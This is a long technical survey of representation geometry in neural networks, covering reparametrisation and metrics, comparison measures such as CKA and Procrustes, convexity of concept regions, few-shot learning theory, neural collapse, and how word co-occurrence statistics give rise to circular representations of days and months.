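Two networks with the same outputs can respond differently to further training. Suppose the output is Wh(x) and we correct an error e on one training input x by taking a gradient step of size η on W, using squared error. The output for another input x′ then changes by

−η · e · h(x)·h(x′)

The dot product of the two representations thus determines how much correcting the output for one input changes the output for the other. In the first example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a dot product of 0, so correcting the first output does not change the second. After the stretch, the representations are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their dot product is 99, and the dot product of (10, 1) with itself is 101, so correcting the first output now changes the second almost as much as the first.

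Hidden-layer distances therefore affect generalisation, though the finished network's outputs don't show it. A network that began training in the stretched coordinates would probably have learned a different function. This also means that the starting weights, the regularisation and the gradient steps make training more likely to reach some of the coordinates that fit the data than others.

### The freedom inside a transformer

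Many language models allow less freedom than the networks in Cain's experiments. In Llama-3.1-8B, each attention or feed-forward step first divides the residual-stream vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. A rotation doesn't change the root mean square, so rotating the vector before or after the division gives the same result.

Stretching one coordinate changes the root mean square that normalization divides by, and the change differs between vectors. The divisor is 1 for (1, 1) and 0.71 for (0, 1). If we multiply the first coordinate by ten, (1, 1) becomes (10, 1) and its divisor rises to 7.1, while (0, 1) and its divisor stay the same. The next matrix is fixed, so it cannot undo a factor that varies from input to input.

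A linear change to the residual stream therefore preserves the outputs exactly only if it is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with scaling all directions equally. Such changes, called scaled isometries, leave every cosine and every ratio of distances unchanged. GPT-2 also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so stretching along one particular direction out of 768 doesn't change its outputs either. The uneven spacing of years in GPT-2 is thus unlikely to result from an arbitrary choice of linear coordinates. But normalisation doesn't rule out two networks reaching the same outputs by different calculations.

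Attention heads allow more freedom. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a head uses its query vectors q and key vectors k only through the dot product q · k. Doubling one coordinate of every query and halving that coordinate of every key leaves all the dot products the same. In standard attention, any invertible matrix can transform the queries, as long as the keys change to compensate. Llama's method of encoding positions restricts this freedom, but each pair of coordinates it rotates together can still have its own scaling factor. Cosines between keys can therefore change while the model's outputs stay the same.

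KeyDiff saves memory by deleting stored keys according to their cosine similarities. If it were applied to two models with identical outputs, it could delete different tokens in each and make their outputs diverge. Yao and colleagues dispute that these cosines can explain what the model computes, but not that KeyDiff works well.

They also accept the objection that training returns one specific network, whose geometry is a fact regardless of what other networks exist. Its actual coordinates are the relevant ones for someone who wants to steer it. But a claim about networks in general also needs evidence that the geometry stays the same across random starting points and training runs.

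### Choosing a metric

Another response is to define distance so that reparametrisation can't affect it. Whitening does this by rescaling the activations until they vary equally in every direction. If Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction, the whitened vectors are Σ^(−1/2)h, and the dot product of two of them is

hᵀ Σ⁻¹ k

Replacing h and k by Dh and Dk turns Σ into DΣDᵀ. The D's then cancel, so the dot product stays the same. In the example, whitening undoes the tenfold stretch.

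The disadvantage of whitening is that it gives all variation equal weight. In Cain's Digits network, the variances ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretched the narrowest direction 49 times as much as the widest. If the narrowest directions contain mostly noise, that noise counts as much as any other variation after whitening.

The result also depends on which inputs are used to compute Σ. If we used only the average vectors for the seven weekdays, whitening would make all seven equally far apart, unless they fit into fewer than six dimensions. Equal distances would not reflect the order of the week. A useful covariance matrix therefore needs far more inputs than the representation has dimensions.

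The last step of a language model scores each token by the dot product of its vector with the final vector, and here too, vectors with different distances between them can give the same outputs. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that applying any invertible matrix A to the token vectors and its inverse transpose to the final vectors leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding the same vector to every token's vector also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it raises or lowers all the scores equally.

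Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose to settle the matter by replacing the dot product with a causal inner product, under which two concepts are perpendicular if they can vary independently, as a word's gender and its language can. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses a version that whitens the vectors with the covariance of the vocabulary's vectors. This formula doesn't use the concepts themselves, so it's possible to test whether independent concepts are perpendicular under it.

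This test is easy to pass. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) find such perpendicular directions almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't appear. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of only about 0.016, and whitening can add to the effect. A cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence that a metric is right. Concepts that depend on each other would be a harder test, because the metric should not make them perpendicular.

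### Measuring a step by its effect on the output

A third approach measures a change in the activations by how much it changes the output. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* does this with the Fisher metric, a standard way to measure small changes in a probability distribution. If a model has token vectors W and next-token probabilities p, a small step v from the final vector has the squared length

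vᵀWᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wv

Wv lists how much the step changes each token's score, and the whole expression is the variance of those changes, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. A step that raises all scores equally has length zero. Under a reparametrisation, W becomes WD⁻¹ and v becomes Dv, so Wv and therefore the length stay the same.

Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers. Raising the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.9 requires a change of 2.2 in the scores, and raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 requires a similar change of 2.3. The Fisher length is 0.93 for the first move but 0.14 for the second, because the second barely changes the prediction. For small steps, this length is proportional to the Hellinger distance between the probabilities before and after the step.

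A pullback metric uses a map between two spaces to measure a step in one by the step it causes in the other. The same construction works for earlier layers, and some researchers use it to choose paths for steering. But it measures only changes in the output we pull back from. If that output is the next-token prediction, the metric can miss differences in meaning that matter only later in the text.

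### Distances that survive retraining

Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, prove that some distances are identifiable, meaning that they must be the same in every model that fits the data equally well. The proof covers generative models in which a decoder turns a short vector, the latent representation, into data such as an image.

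Suppose two decoders can produce exactly the same set of images. Each point in the first model's latent space then has a partner in the second's that decodes to the same image. The two latent spaces may be warped versions of each other, so the straight-line distance between two points can differ from the distance between their partners. But a path in the first space and its partner path in the second decode to the same sequence of images, so they have the same length when measured in image space. The geodesic distance is the length of the shortest such path, so it is identifiable because it is the same in both models.

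The theorem assumes that the decoders are smooth, that no two latent points give the same image, and that the image changes at a nonzero rate in every latent direction. Straight-line distances in latent space are identifiable only if the set of images is flat.

The team trained 30 models from different random starting points on handwritten digits, and another 30 on photographs of faces. Within each set, they compared distances between the same 100 pairs of test images. On both datasets, geodesic distances varied less from model to model than straight-line distances. The geodesic distances still varied because real models fit the data only approximately.

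Someone still has to choose a metric, but now on the data, by deciding how far apart two images are. Syrota and colleagues argue that this is easier, because most data come with units of measurement. Text has no such units, so for a language model the natural substitute would be a distance between output probabilities. An identifiable distance is also not necessarily informative. As Syrota and colleagues note, a rule that puts every two different points at distance 1 is identifiable.

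### What the comparison measures compare

Separately trained networks rarely use the same coordinates and may not even have the same number of them. To find out whether the networks agree, researchers need a measure that ignores these harmless differences.

Procrustes analysis rotates one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible. If M₁ and M₂ contain the two networks' activations for the same inputs, the Procrustes distance is the smallest value of ‖M₁ − QM₂‖² over all rotations and reflections Q.

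Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids matching coordinates. For each network, it subtracts the average activation and fills a table with the dot products between all pairs of inputs. If K and L are the two tables, the score is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

which is 1 when the tables match up to a common factor. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for combinations of one network's coordinates that correlate with combinations of the other's.

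Yao and colleagues sort these and other quantities by the changes that leave them the same:

| Linear changes that have no effect | Quantities |
|---|---|
| any invertible map | rank, CCA |
| rotation and uniform scaling | angles between directions, nearest-neighbour agreement, estimated intrinsic dimension, CKA |
| rotation only | Euclidean distance, Procrustes distance |

If a layer represents four inputs as the corners of a square, (±1, ±1), stretching the first coordinate tenfold changes the distances between them, but a compensating change in the next layer would keep the network's outputs identical. CCA gives perfect agreement between the original and stretched representations, while CKA gives 0.71. A low CKA score therefore doesn't prove that two networks compute different functions.

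CCA, by contrast, generally can't tell any two networks apart when their representations have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, because it ignores every invertible linear map. Whitening the representations of the seven weekdays erases their order for the same reason.

### The flat sheet and the Swiss roll

Procrustes and CKA both compare the positions of activations in the surrounding space. In *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026) argue that this can miss important distances, those along the surface on which the activations lie. If one network represents its inputs on a flat sheet and another on the same sheet rolled up, the two representations differ greatly by Procrustes and CKA, although all distances along the surface are the same. Conversely, a finely pleated sheet nearly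 coincides with a flat one, so the measured difference is small, although a path across the pleats can be twice as long.

Their alternative, metric similarity analysis, compares how two networks stretch small steps between inputs. At each input, it computes each network's pullback metric G = JᵀJ, where J is the matrix of derivatives from the input manifold's coordinates to the activations. It then finds the directions in which one network stretches a step most and least relative to the other. The distance at that input is 1 minus the ratio of the smallest relative stretch to the largest, and the final score is the average of these distances over inputs. If, at some input, one network stretches steps three times as much as the other in one direction and equally in the perpendicular direction, the distance there is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67.

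Metric similarity analysis was tested on small networks that sorted points in a square into classes. Networks with small starting weights learned useful features (rich learning), while those with large starting weights stayed close to their random start (lazy learning). The two kinds were almost identical by the Procrustes measure, but metric similarity analysis separated them clearly because the rich networks had pulled points towards the centres of their classes.

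The method doesn't solve the problem of reparametrisation, because it measures steps in the hidden layer with Euclidean distance. In the example of the stretched square, it would give a distance of 0.9 between two networks that can have identical outputs. Applying the method to output probabilities through the Fisher metric avoids this problem, as Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino do for an image generator.

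The standard version also can't tell curves apart. A curve has only one direction to stretch, so the smallest and largest relative stretch are equal and the distance is always zero. Two networks could space the years of a century differently and still have a distance of zero. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino allow other ways of comparing the two metrics, and one that accounts for scale would detect this difference. The method requires a well-described input manifold, which text lacks, whereas CKA needs only a sample of activations.

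### Agreement between separately trained networks

If training set a network's coordinates arbitrarily, which inputs have similar representations would often differ between separately trained networks. Finding the same similarities across networks is therefore evidence that the distances aren't arbitrary. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) brings together methods that rely on these shared similarities. One of them, relative representations, describes each input by its cosine similarity to each of a fixed set of reference examples. Rotating or uniformly scaling the representations doesn't change this description, but stretching them more in some directions than in others does.

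Maiorca reports that independently trained networks share enough of these angles that researchers can connect part of one network to part of another without retraining them together. This is hard to explain if networks differ by arbitrary stretches. But a combined network can work well with just enough shared structure for its task, so its success doesn't show that all the distances match. Syrota and colleagues found geodesic distances more stable than straight-line ones, but they also cite evidence that straight-line distances are stable enough to be useful.

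The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024, holds that different networks, even those trained on different kinds of data such as images and text, are converging on a shared representation of the world. Yao and colleagues object that the hypothesis is neither true nor false until someone specifies which differences between representations to ignore.

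If a test ignores all invertible linear differences between representations, two networks can pass it almost automatically when the sample is small. A test that ignores only rotations is generally too strict for networks with different widths, tokens and training objectives. Existing tests fall between these extremes because they compare nearest neighbours or tables of similarities, which don't change when a representation is rotated or uniformly scaled. Their results also depend on the inputs, since two networks can agree on one collection of images or texts and disagree on another.

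A positive result on such a test would be evidence against the idea that neighbours in activation space result only from an arbitrary choice of coordinates, at least for the inputs tested. It wouldn't show that the shared distances measure similarity in the world, because networks with similar architectures and training methods could share the same distortions, and networks trained on the same text could be reproducing its statistics.

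## Concepts as regions of the representation space

A linear change of a network's coordinates can alter which activations are nearest neighbours, but a point on the straight line between two others stays there. Straight lines are therefore a safer basis than distances for describing what a network has learned, and convexity can be defined with straight lines alone. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A disc and a cube are convex, while a ring and a crescent are not.

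Peter Gärdenfors, a Swedish philosopher and cognitive scientist, has argued since 1990 that natural concepts are convex regions of a conceptual space. The dimensions of this space are qualities that people can compare, such as hue, brightness and size, and are grouped into domains, such as colour or shape. "Natural" is meant fairly loosely here. In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) quote Corina Strößner's description of natural concepts as often being ones that many languages have a word for and that people acquire without much instruction.

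Several arguments support the thesis:

- If two things are both birds, something halfway between them should be a bird as well. A learner who knows two instances can then fill in everything between them.
- If people classify a thing by its nearest prototype, or typical example, the resulting regions are convex. The points nearer to prototype A than to prototype B lie on one side of a flat boundary. The region for A is the overlap of all such half-spaces, and an overlap of convex sets is convex.
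- One prototype per concept divides up the whole space, so a learner needs only a few examples and none of them has to be near a boundary.
- Two speakers who learned a word from different examples can still agree on most of its uses.

Hernández-Conde argues in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* that all the arguments for convexity rest on controversial assumptions. The first argument is nearly circular, because its premise, that what lies between two instances is an instance, is the definition of convexity. The prototype argument requires Euclidean distance. With city-block distance, which fits human judgements better for attributes such as size and orientation, a concept's region can be non-convex. If the prototypes are at (0, 0) and (8, 4), the points (1, 8) and (5, 0) are both nearer to the first prototype, but their midpoint, (3, 4), is 7 from the first and 5 from the second,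 so it belongs to the other concept.

### Grue, "not red" and "red or blue"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to illustrate a problem about induction. A thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald found so far is both green and grue, so the problem is to explain why we should expect emeralds first observed next century to be green rather than blue.

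Gärdenfors argues that grue is not a natural concept because its region is not convex. In a space whose axes are colour and date of first observation, a green object from 2045 and a blue one from 2095 are both grue. A fifth of the way along the line between them is an object from 2055 whose colour is a fifth of the way from green to blue. This object is still green, so it isn't grue, because objects first observed after 2050 must be blue to be grue.

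This answer depends on the choice of axes. Goodman also defined "bleen", which swaps the two colours. On an axis that runs from grue to bleen instead of from green to blue, grue is convex and green is not. Linear changes of coordinates preserve convexity, but swapping two colours after a certain date is not a linear change. Gärdenfors therefore needs an independent reason to prefer some dimensions over others. He can appeal to perception for people, but a network's dimensions come from its activations, and training could in principle produce ones in which grue is convex.

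Ordinary phrases can fail the test too. Purple and orange are both "not red", but red lies between them on the scale of hues. Red and blue are both "red or blue", but the purple between them is neither. Combining convex concepts with "and" gives another convex concept, because the overlap of two convex regions is convex. The theory thus predicts that languages will rarely have basic words for negations or for unions of unrelated colours, which seems right.

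Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues (2022), in *The Conceptual VAE*, built a network that follows the theory and trained it on simple images of coloured shapes, each with four labels such as "blue, small, circle, top". The network has a separate dimension for each of the four domains and represents each word as a bell curve on its dimension. The values at which a bell curve exceeds any given height form an unbroken interval, so the concepts are convex by design. The learned curves also put the colours in the order of the spectrum. But Shaikh and colleagues supplied the domains, so the experiment does not show whether ordinary networks learn convex concepts.

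### Convexity on curves and in samples

Measuring convexity in a trained network requires a more exact definition. A region is convex in the Euclidean sense if it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points x and y, meaning every point tx + (1 − t)y with t between 0 and 1. Straight lines can leave a curved surface, so if the activations lie on one, geodesic convexity is the natural version. A region is geodesically convex if, for any two of its points, at least one shortest path between them along the surface stays inside the region.

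Researchers have only a sample of points from the surface, so graph convexity replaces the surface with a network of links between neighbouring points. It requires at least one shortest route through the links between any two points in a concept to stay within that concept.

A region can be convex in the geodesic sense but not in the Euclidean sense, or the other way round. A quarter of a circle is geodesically convex on the circle, but the straight line between its ends leaves the circle. Conversely, two separate clusters of cat pictures can lie on the same side of a flat boundary, in a region that is convex in the Euclidean sense. The shortest path between the clusters along the data manifold may pass through pictures of dogs, or there may be no such path.

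Graph convexity depends on which points are neighbours, so, unlike Euclidean convexity, it is only guaranteed to be preserved under rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling.

### Why the last layer is always convex

A classifier's last step computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the network predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose "cat" scores 5 and "dog" scores 2 at one point, and they score 3 and 1 at another. Halfway between the points, their scores are the averages, 4 and 1.5, so "cat" still scores higher. The same holds for every other class and every point between the two, so the region where the network predicts "cat" is convex.

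The proof holds whatever the classes are and however well the network has learned them. A classifier trained to recognise grue objects would also have a convex region for "grue" at the last layer, and even a classifier with random weights has convex regions there. Convexity at that layer is therefore no evidence for Gärdenfors's thesis, and a test has to use earlier layers, where the layers that follow can bend the boundaries.

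### Convexity in five networks

Tětková and colleagues measured convexity layer by layer in five networks pretrained on unlabeled data. They compared a frozen version of each network, in which they trained only a linear classifier on top of the last layer, with a fine-tuned version, in which they trained most or all of the network on the labels.

| Data | Network | Classes | Accuracy, frozen | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Graph score with random labels |
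|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | data2vec | 1,000 | 46.8% | 83.6% | 0.1% |
| Wrist movements of 152 people | ResNet-V2 | 4 | 72.2% | 77.0% | 25% |
| Spoken digits | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 | 64% | 99.9% | 9% |
| Newsgroup posts | RoBERTa | 20 | 60% | 68.9% | 5% |
| Images of blood cells | I-JEPA | 8 | 85.3% | 93.5% | 13% |

They defined each class by the network's predictions rather than the true labels. To score Euclidean convexity at a layer, they picked pairs of inputs that the network assigned to the same class. They placed ten evenly spaced points on the line between each pair's activations and ran the rest of the network on each point. The score is the share of points that the network still assigned to that class.

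To measure graph convexity, they linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest route between two members of a class. The score is the share of intermediate stops that belong to the class. A route with four intermediate stops, three of them in the class, scores 0.75. A pair scores 1 if the two points are directly linked and 0 if there is no route between them.

All the graph scores were well above those for randomly assigned labels, and both kinds of convexity generally increased with fine-tuning. In the movement network, the frozen version's Euclidean score rose from about 80% at the first measured layer to the guaranteed 100% at the last. For blood cells, the graph score levelled off at 78.4% in the frozen version and 98.9% after fine-tuning. In RoBERTa, the only language model of the five, the Euclidean score rose sharply in the second half of the frozen network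 while the graph score stayed nearly flat. Tětková and colleagues attribute the difference to classes that consist of several disconnected pieces.

Random labels are an easy baseline to beat. They have no relation to an input's position, so points along a path through the graph belong to the right class only by chance, about once in 1,000 for ImageNet. Any labelling that changes gradually across the space would do much better, even a meaningless one. The labels in this study come from a classifier that divides the last layer with flat boundaries, so some convexity is likely in the layers just before it. A harder baseline would be to apply the same procedure to networks with random weights. If their early layers scored nearly as high as those of trained networks, convexity would reflect the architecture rather than what the network had learned.

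### Predicting what a network will learn

Tětková and colleagues also tested the claim that convexity helps learning. For each class, they compared convexity in the frozen network with recall after fine-tuning, the share of the class's examples that the network labels correctly. The correlation was 0.22 ± 0.06 for graph convexity and 0.24 ± 0.06 for Euclidean convexity.

The paper calls this a strong association, but correlations of that size account for only 5% to 6% of the variation in recall. The work later appeared in *Nature Communications*. The university's news item, *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025), makes an even firmer claim, that the more convex the regions are, the better the model will learn a specialist task, but the 2023 figures support only a slight tendency.

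Pooling the datasets makes even this tendency hard to interpret. Convexity scores depend on the number of classes, and the paper warns against comparing them across domains. A dataset with few classes, high convexity scores and high recall would contribute to the correlation even if convexity and recall were unrelated within it. A thousand of the 1,042 classes come from ImageNet, a set of photographs, so the result is probably weak evidence about text.

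A class that looks unlike all the others would be convex before fine-tuning and easy to recognise afterwards, without one causing the other. A study could check for this by testing whether convexity still predicts recall after fine-tuning when controlling for the frozen network's recall. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* finds that convexity in vision transformers correlates with how well the models match human behaviour, but this correlation may not be causal either.

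### Learning a concept from a few examples

*Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky, 2022) gives a more exact account of how the shape of a concept affects learning. It tests ResNet50, an image classifier trained on 1,000 categories, on 1,000 categories it had never seen, such as coatis and numbats. For each pair of new categories, a learner leaves the network unchanged and averages its representations of a few example images from each category to get two prototypes, then assigns every further image to the nearer one.

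The learner was right 92.0% of the time with one example of each category and 98.6% with five, where guessing gives 50%. With five examples, the same method reached only 66% on raw pixels and 56% on the representations of an untrained ResNet50.

Convexity cannot explain this success, because the boundary between two prototypes is flat, which makes both regions convex even in the untrained network. Interpolating between known instances doesn't explain it either, because a new photograph will almost never fall inside the convex hull of five images in ResNet50's 2,048-dimensional space. Gärdenfors's argument about prototypes fits these results better than his other arguments do, but it doesn't explain why the nearest prototype is so often the right one.

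Sorscher and colleagues answer this with a formula. They treat the representations of each concept as a cloud with a centre and a spread in each direction. An image of concept a goes to the wrong prototype with probability H(SNR), where H(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. It is 0.5 at z = 0, 0.16 at 1 and 0.02 at 2. The signal-to-noise ratio is approximately

SNR = ½ · [‖Δx₀‖² + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √[1/(m·D_a) + ‖Δx₀·U_b‖²/m + ‖Δx₀·U_a‖²]

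where m is the number of examples of each concept. The learner makes a mistake when an image is farther from its own prototype than from the other one, and each term describes something that affects the difference between these two distances.

The signal, ‖Δx₀‖², is the squared distance between the two concepts' centres divided by R_a², the mean squared distance of concept a's examples from their own centre. Concepts are easy to distinguish when their centres are far apart relative to the spread of their examples.

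The term with R_b²/R_a² is a bias. The average of m examples lies at a squared distance of about R²/m from the true centre. If concept a has the larger cloud, its prototype is farther from its true centre, and images of a more often end up closer to b's prototype. A learner may therefore mistake coatis for numbats much more often than the reverse. The bias disappears with more examples.

D_a is the effective number of directions in which a's examples spread. In *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, Kishida defines it as the square of the sum of the squared radii in all directions, divided by the sum of the fourth powers of the radii. Four directions with squared radii of 1 give D_a = 4. If one squared radius is 9 instead, D_a falls to 144/84, or about 1.7.

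The last two terms measure overlap between signal and noise, meaning variation along the line that joins the centres. The part due to the prototype of b shrinks as m grows, but the part due to the new image does not, because an image that is displaced from its own centre towards the other one stays hard to classify however accurate the prototypes are.

Suppose the two clouds are the same size, the signal is 0.5, and 2% of each concept's variation lies along the line between the centres, which makes each overlap term 0.01. With D = 50 and one example, the ratio is 0.25/√(0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 1.25, and the error rate is 10.6%. Other cases work out as follows:

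| Examples per concept | D = 10 | D = 50 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5% | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 8.1% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| unlimited | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

A signal of 0.5 means that the centres of two concepts' clouds are closer to each other than a typical example is to its own centre. Even so, a single example of each concept is enough to classify most images correctly.

### Why more dimensions can help

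D measures how widely a cloud of points spreads over straight directions, which is different from its intrinsic dimension. A curve that winds through 50 directions has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but can have a D near 50. This difference partly reconciles the benefit of a larger D with the curse of dimensionality and with the finding by Ansuini and colleagues that more accurate image networks have a lower intrinsic dimension in the last hidden layer.

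The formula also holds the overall size of the cloud fixed as D changes. Spreading the same amount of variation over more directions leaves less in each, so a new image and the errors in a prototype rarely point the same way. Comparing an image with an average doesn't require near neighbours, so their rarity in high dimensions is not a problem here.

Brains and artificial networks seem to differ in what makes few-shot classification more accurate. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) applied the theory to brain scans of people looking at pictures. Some areas of visual cortex supported more accurate few-shot classification than others, mainly because the centres of their clouds were farther apart. Across most layers of artificial networks, accuracy varied mainly with the number of dimensions of the clouds, so similar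 accuracy is weak evidence of similar geometry.

### Regions in language models

*Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* applies the same theory to categories of concepts in each layer of Llama 3 8B and confirms that the theory also applies to an OpenAI embedding model. It finds geometric properties, and changes in them across layers, that are specific to language models, so results from image networks may not hold for language models.

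*Representational Geometry Reveals How Context Structures Concept Spaces in Language Models* argues against treating concepts as stationary geometric objects, because context transforms them. In the few-shot formula, the centre and radius of the cloud for "bird" depend on which sentences the researchers collect. The cloud could be small if the sentences come from encyclopedia articles, and much larger if they also come from badminton reports, where "bird" can mean a shuttlecock.

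*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* proposes that models represent a category with several values, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, as a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and, in this case, one corner per value. It tests this on Gemma and Llama 3. But in thousands of dimensions almost any small set of vectors forms such a polytope, just as any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, so finding one is not evidence that a model treats the category as a convex region. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* finds these polytopes as widespread as the perpendicular directions it also examines.

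### Neural collapse and transfer

If tight, well-separated clouds are easy to learn, the ideal might be to shrink every concept to a point. Image classifiers come close to this on their training data. In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, which occurs when training continues after a classifier has stopped making errors on its training images. The last-layer representations of all the training images in a class converge on their average. The class averages move as far apart as possible, until every pair forms the same angle, measured from their common centre. With ten classes, the cosine of that angle is −1/9. The network also comes to classify images as if by choosing the nearest class average, so a collapsed classifier is a prototype classifier of the kind Gärdenfors had in mind.

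It is less obvious that collapse helps with new concepts. If all pictures of dogs had the same representation, nobody could use it to tell spaniels from poodles. The network would have kept only the label, much like a network that represents each training input by its own label.

The few-shot formula suggests that, short of complete collapse, tightness alone does not harm transfer, because every term in the formula is a ratio. If the whole cloud of dogs shrinks to a tenth of its size, the distance between the average spaniel and the average poodle shrinks tenfold, but so does the spread of each breed, and the predicted error stays the same. Transfer suffers if training removes differences between breeds faster than differences in pose and lighting, and benefits if it removes them more slowly. Measures of collapse usually report how far a class has shrunk relative to its distance from other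 classes, which does not distinguish these cases.

Sorscher and colleagues found that, across a range of architectures, networks that were better at recognising their training categories were also better at learning new categories from a few examples (r = 0.92). This counts against the view that training on a fixed set of categories generally makes a network bad at learning new ones. Models trained without category labels also did well. But these networks differ in many ways besides how tightly they pack their classes, and learning new animals is an easier test than learning finer divisions of old classes. To measure the effect of collapse itself, researchers would need to save copies of one network before and during collapse and test them all on both kinds of task.

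### Correlation and cause

Geometry has a causal effect on the error of a learner that compares images with prototypes. The formula gives the learner's error rate as a function of the clouds' positions, so moving the clouds changes the error. This may not hold for the network that produced the representations, because it may not use prototypes or distances at all.

A change of coordinates can greatly reduce few-shot accuracy without affecting the network's accuracy on its original task. For two concepts with D = 50, equal variation in all 50 directions, a signal of 0.5 and no overlap, the formula gives a one-shot error of about 4%. Stretching one of these directions tenfold, along which the centres do not differ, lowers the signal to 0.17 and D to 2.2. The predicted error of the prototype learner rises to about 45%, close to guessing. If the next layer undoes the stretch, the network's outputs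 are exactly the same as before. Few-shot accuracy therefore depends on the coordinates in which training happened to leave the representation.

Euclidean convexity, by contrast, still holds after the stretch, so it could be a property of what the network computes and not just of its coordinates. However, the evidence that it helps learning is a weak correlation.

Changing the geometry and observing the result would give stronger evidence. *Emergent Structured Representations Support* (2026) does this for a task in which language models infer a concept from its description after seeing a few demonstrations. It identifies a subspace of the activations in which the relations between concepts stay the same across layers and demonstrations, and its interventions indicate that the model uses this subspace to reach its answer. This is evidence that the relations between concepts affect the answer,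 but not that the convexity of any one concept does. To test convexity, researchers could train two copies of a network, one with a penalty for non-convex classes, and compare how quickly they learn new classes.

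## How training data and prediction produce geometric structure

Language models arrange the weekdays and the months in rings, although nobody programs this arrangement into them. The rings must come from the training data, from the task of predicting it, or from some tendency of the training method. The simplest explanation uses only counts of which words occur near each other.

### From word counts to a circle

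Suppose we count how often each pair of days of the week occurs within a few words of each other, and the count depends only on how many days separate them. In the made-up example below, each day's counts add up to 280, so if the days occurred independently, every count would be 40. The excess is the actual count divided by 40, minus 1.

| Days apart | Count | Excess | Dot product of two-number vectors |
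|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 30 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 20 | −0.50 | −0.60 |

Written out for all pairs, the excesses form a seven-by-seven circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front. The eigenvectors of a matrix are the vectors that it only rescales, and the eigenvalues are the scaling factors. For this matrix they are sines and cosines. To see why, give day j the value cos(kj), where k is a whole number times 360°/7. The days d steps before and after it contribute values in proportion to

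cos(kj − kd) + cos(kj + kd) = 2 cos(kd) cos(kj)

which is the value at day j times a number that is the same for every day. The matrix therefore rescales the whole wave without changing its shape. The waves with one cycle per week have an eigenvalue of 2.32, those with two cycles 0.72 and those with three 0.46.

A word embedding model such as word2vec learns one vector per word such that the vectors' dot products roughly match a table like this one. If each day gets only two numbers, the best match uses the two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalue, the cosine and sine with one cycle per week. Day j then sits at 0.81 · (cos(360°j/7), sin(360°j/7)), a point on a circle. The table's last column shows how well these vectors reproduce the excesses.

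The symmetry produces a circle, but the days follow calendar order around it only if nearby days occur together more often than distant ones. If adjacent days had a co-occurrence count of 20, days two apart 50 and days three apart 30, the same calculation would arrange them around the circle in the order Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove the general result for words evenly spaced on a loop. Instead of the excess they use

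M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

where Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur together and Pᵢ is how often word i occurs. This is close to the logarithm of the ratio between actual and expected co-occurrence. They tested the theory on embeddings from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and on activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. In both, the months lay close to the predicted loop.

For sequences that don't wrap around, such as calendar years, the theory predicts an open curve whose coordinates are waves of increasing frequency and decreasing size. The slowest waves produce the overall arc, and the faster ones add the smaller bends seen in three-dimensional plots. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the curve has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that how often they appear with other years no longer depends only on the time between them.

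The length of such a curve depends on how many dimensions the model keeps, so it can partly reflect the model's size. Karkada and colleagues find that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the time between two months or two years. A continuous curve whose dot products matched this decay exactly would be infinitely long, because ever faster waves would keep adding length. The same holds for cosine similarities that follow Shepard's exponential law. An embedding with few dimensions drops the fast waves, so its curve is smooth and has finite length.

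The symmetry also implies that consecutive years should be about equally far apart, since every pair of consecutive years has the same co-occurrence. GPT-2 small's representations of years get farther apart towards the present, so either the symmetry doesn't hold in its training text or something other than pairwise counts affects the spacing.

The proofs apply to word embedding models and assume that M has no negative eigenvalues, but in the Wikipedia data about half are negative. The theory still predicts the shapes of the waves and their relative sizes, but usually gets their absolute size wrong. It also can't describe how a language model uses context. For example, simple embeddings misplace the word "May" among the months because it is also a verb. In Gemma, it moves into place over successive layers when the prompt makes clear that it means the month.

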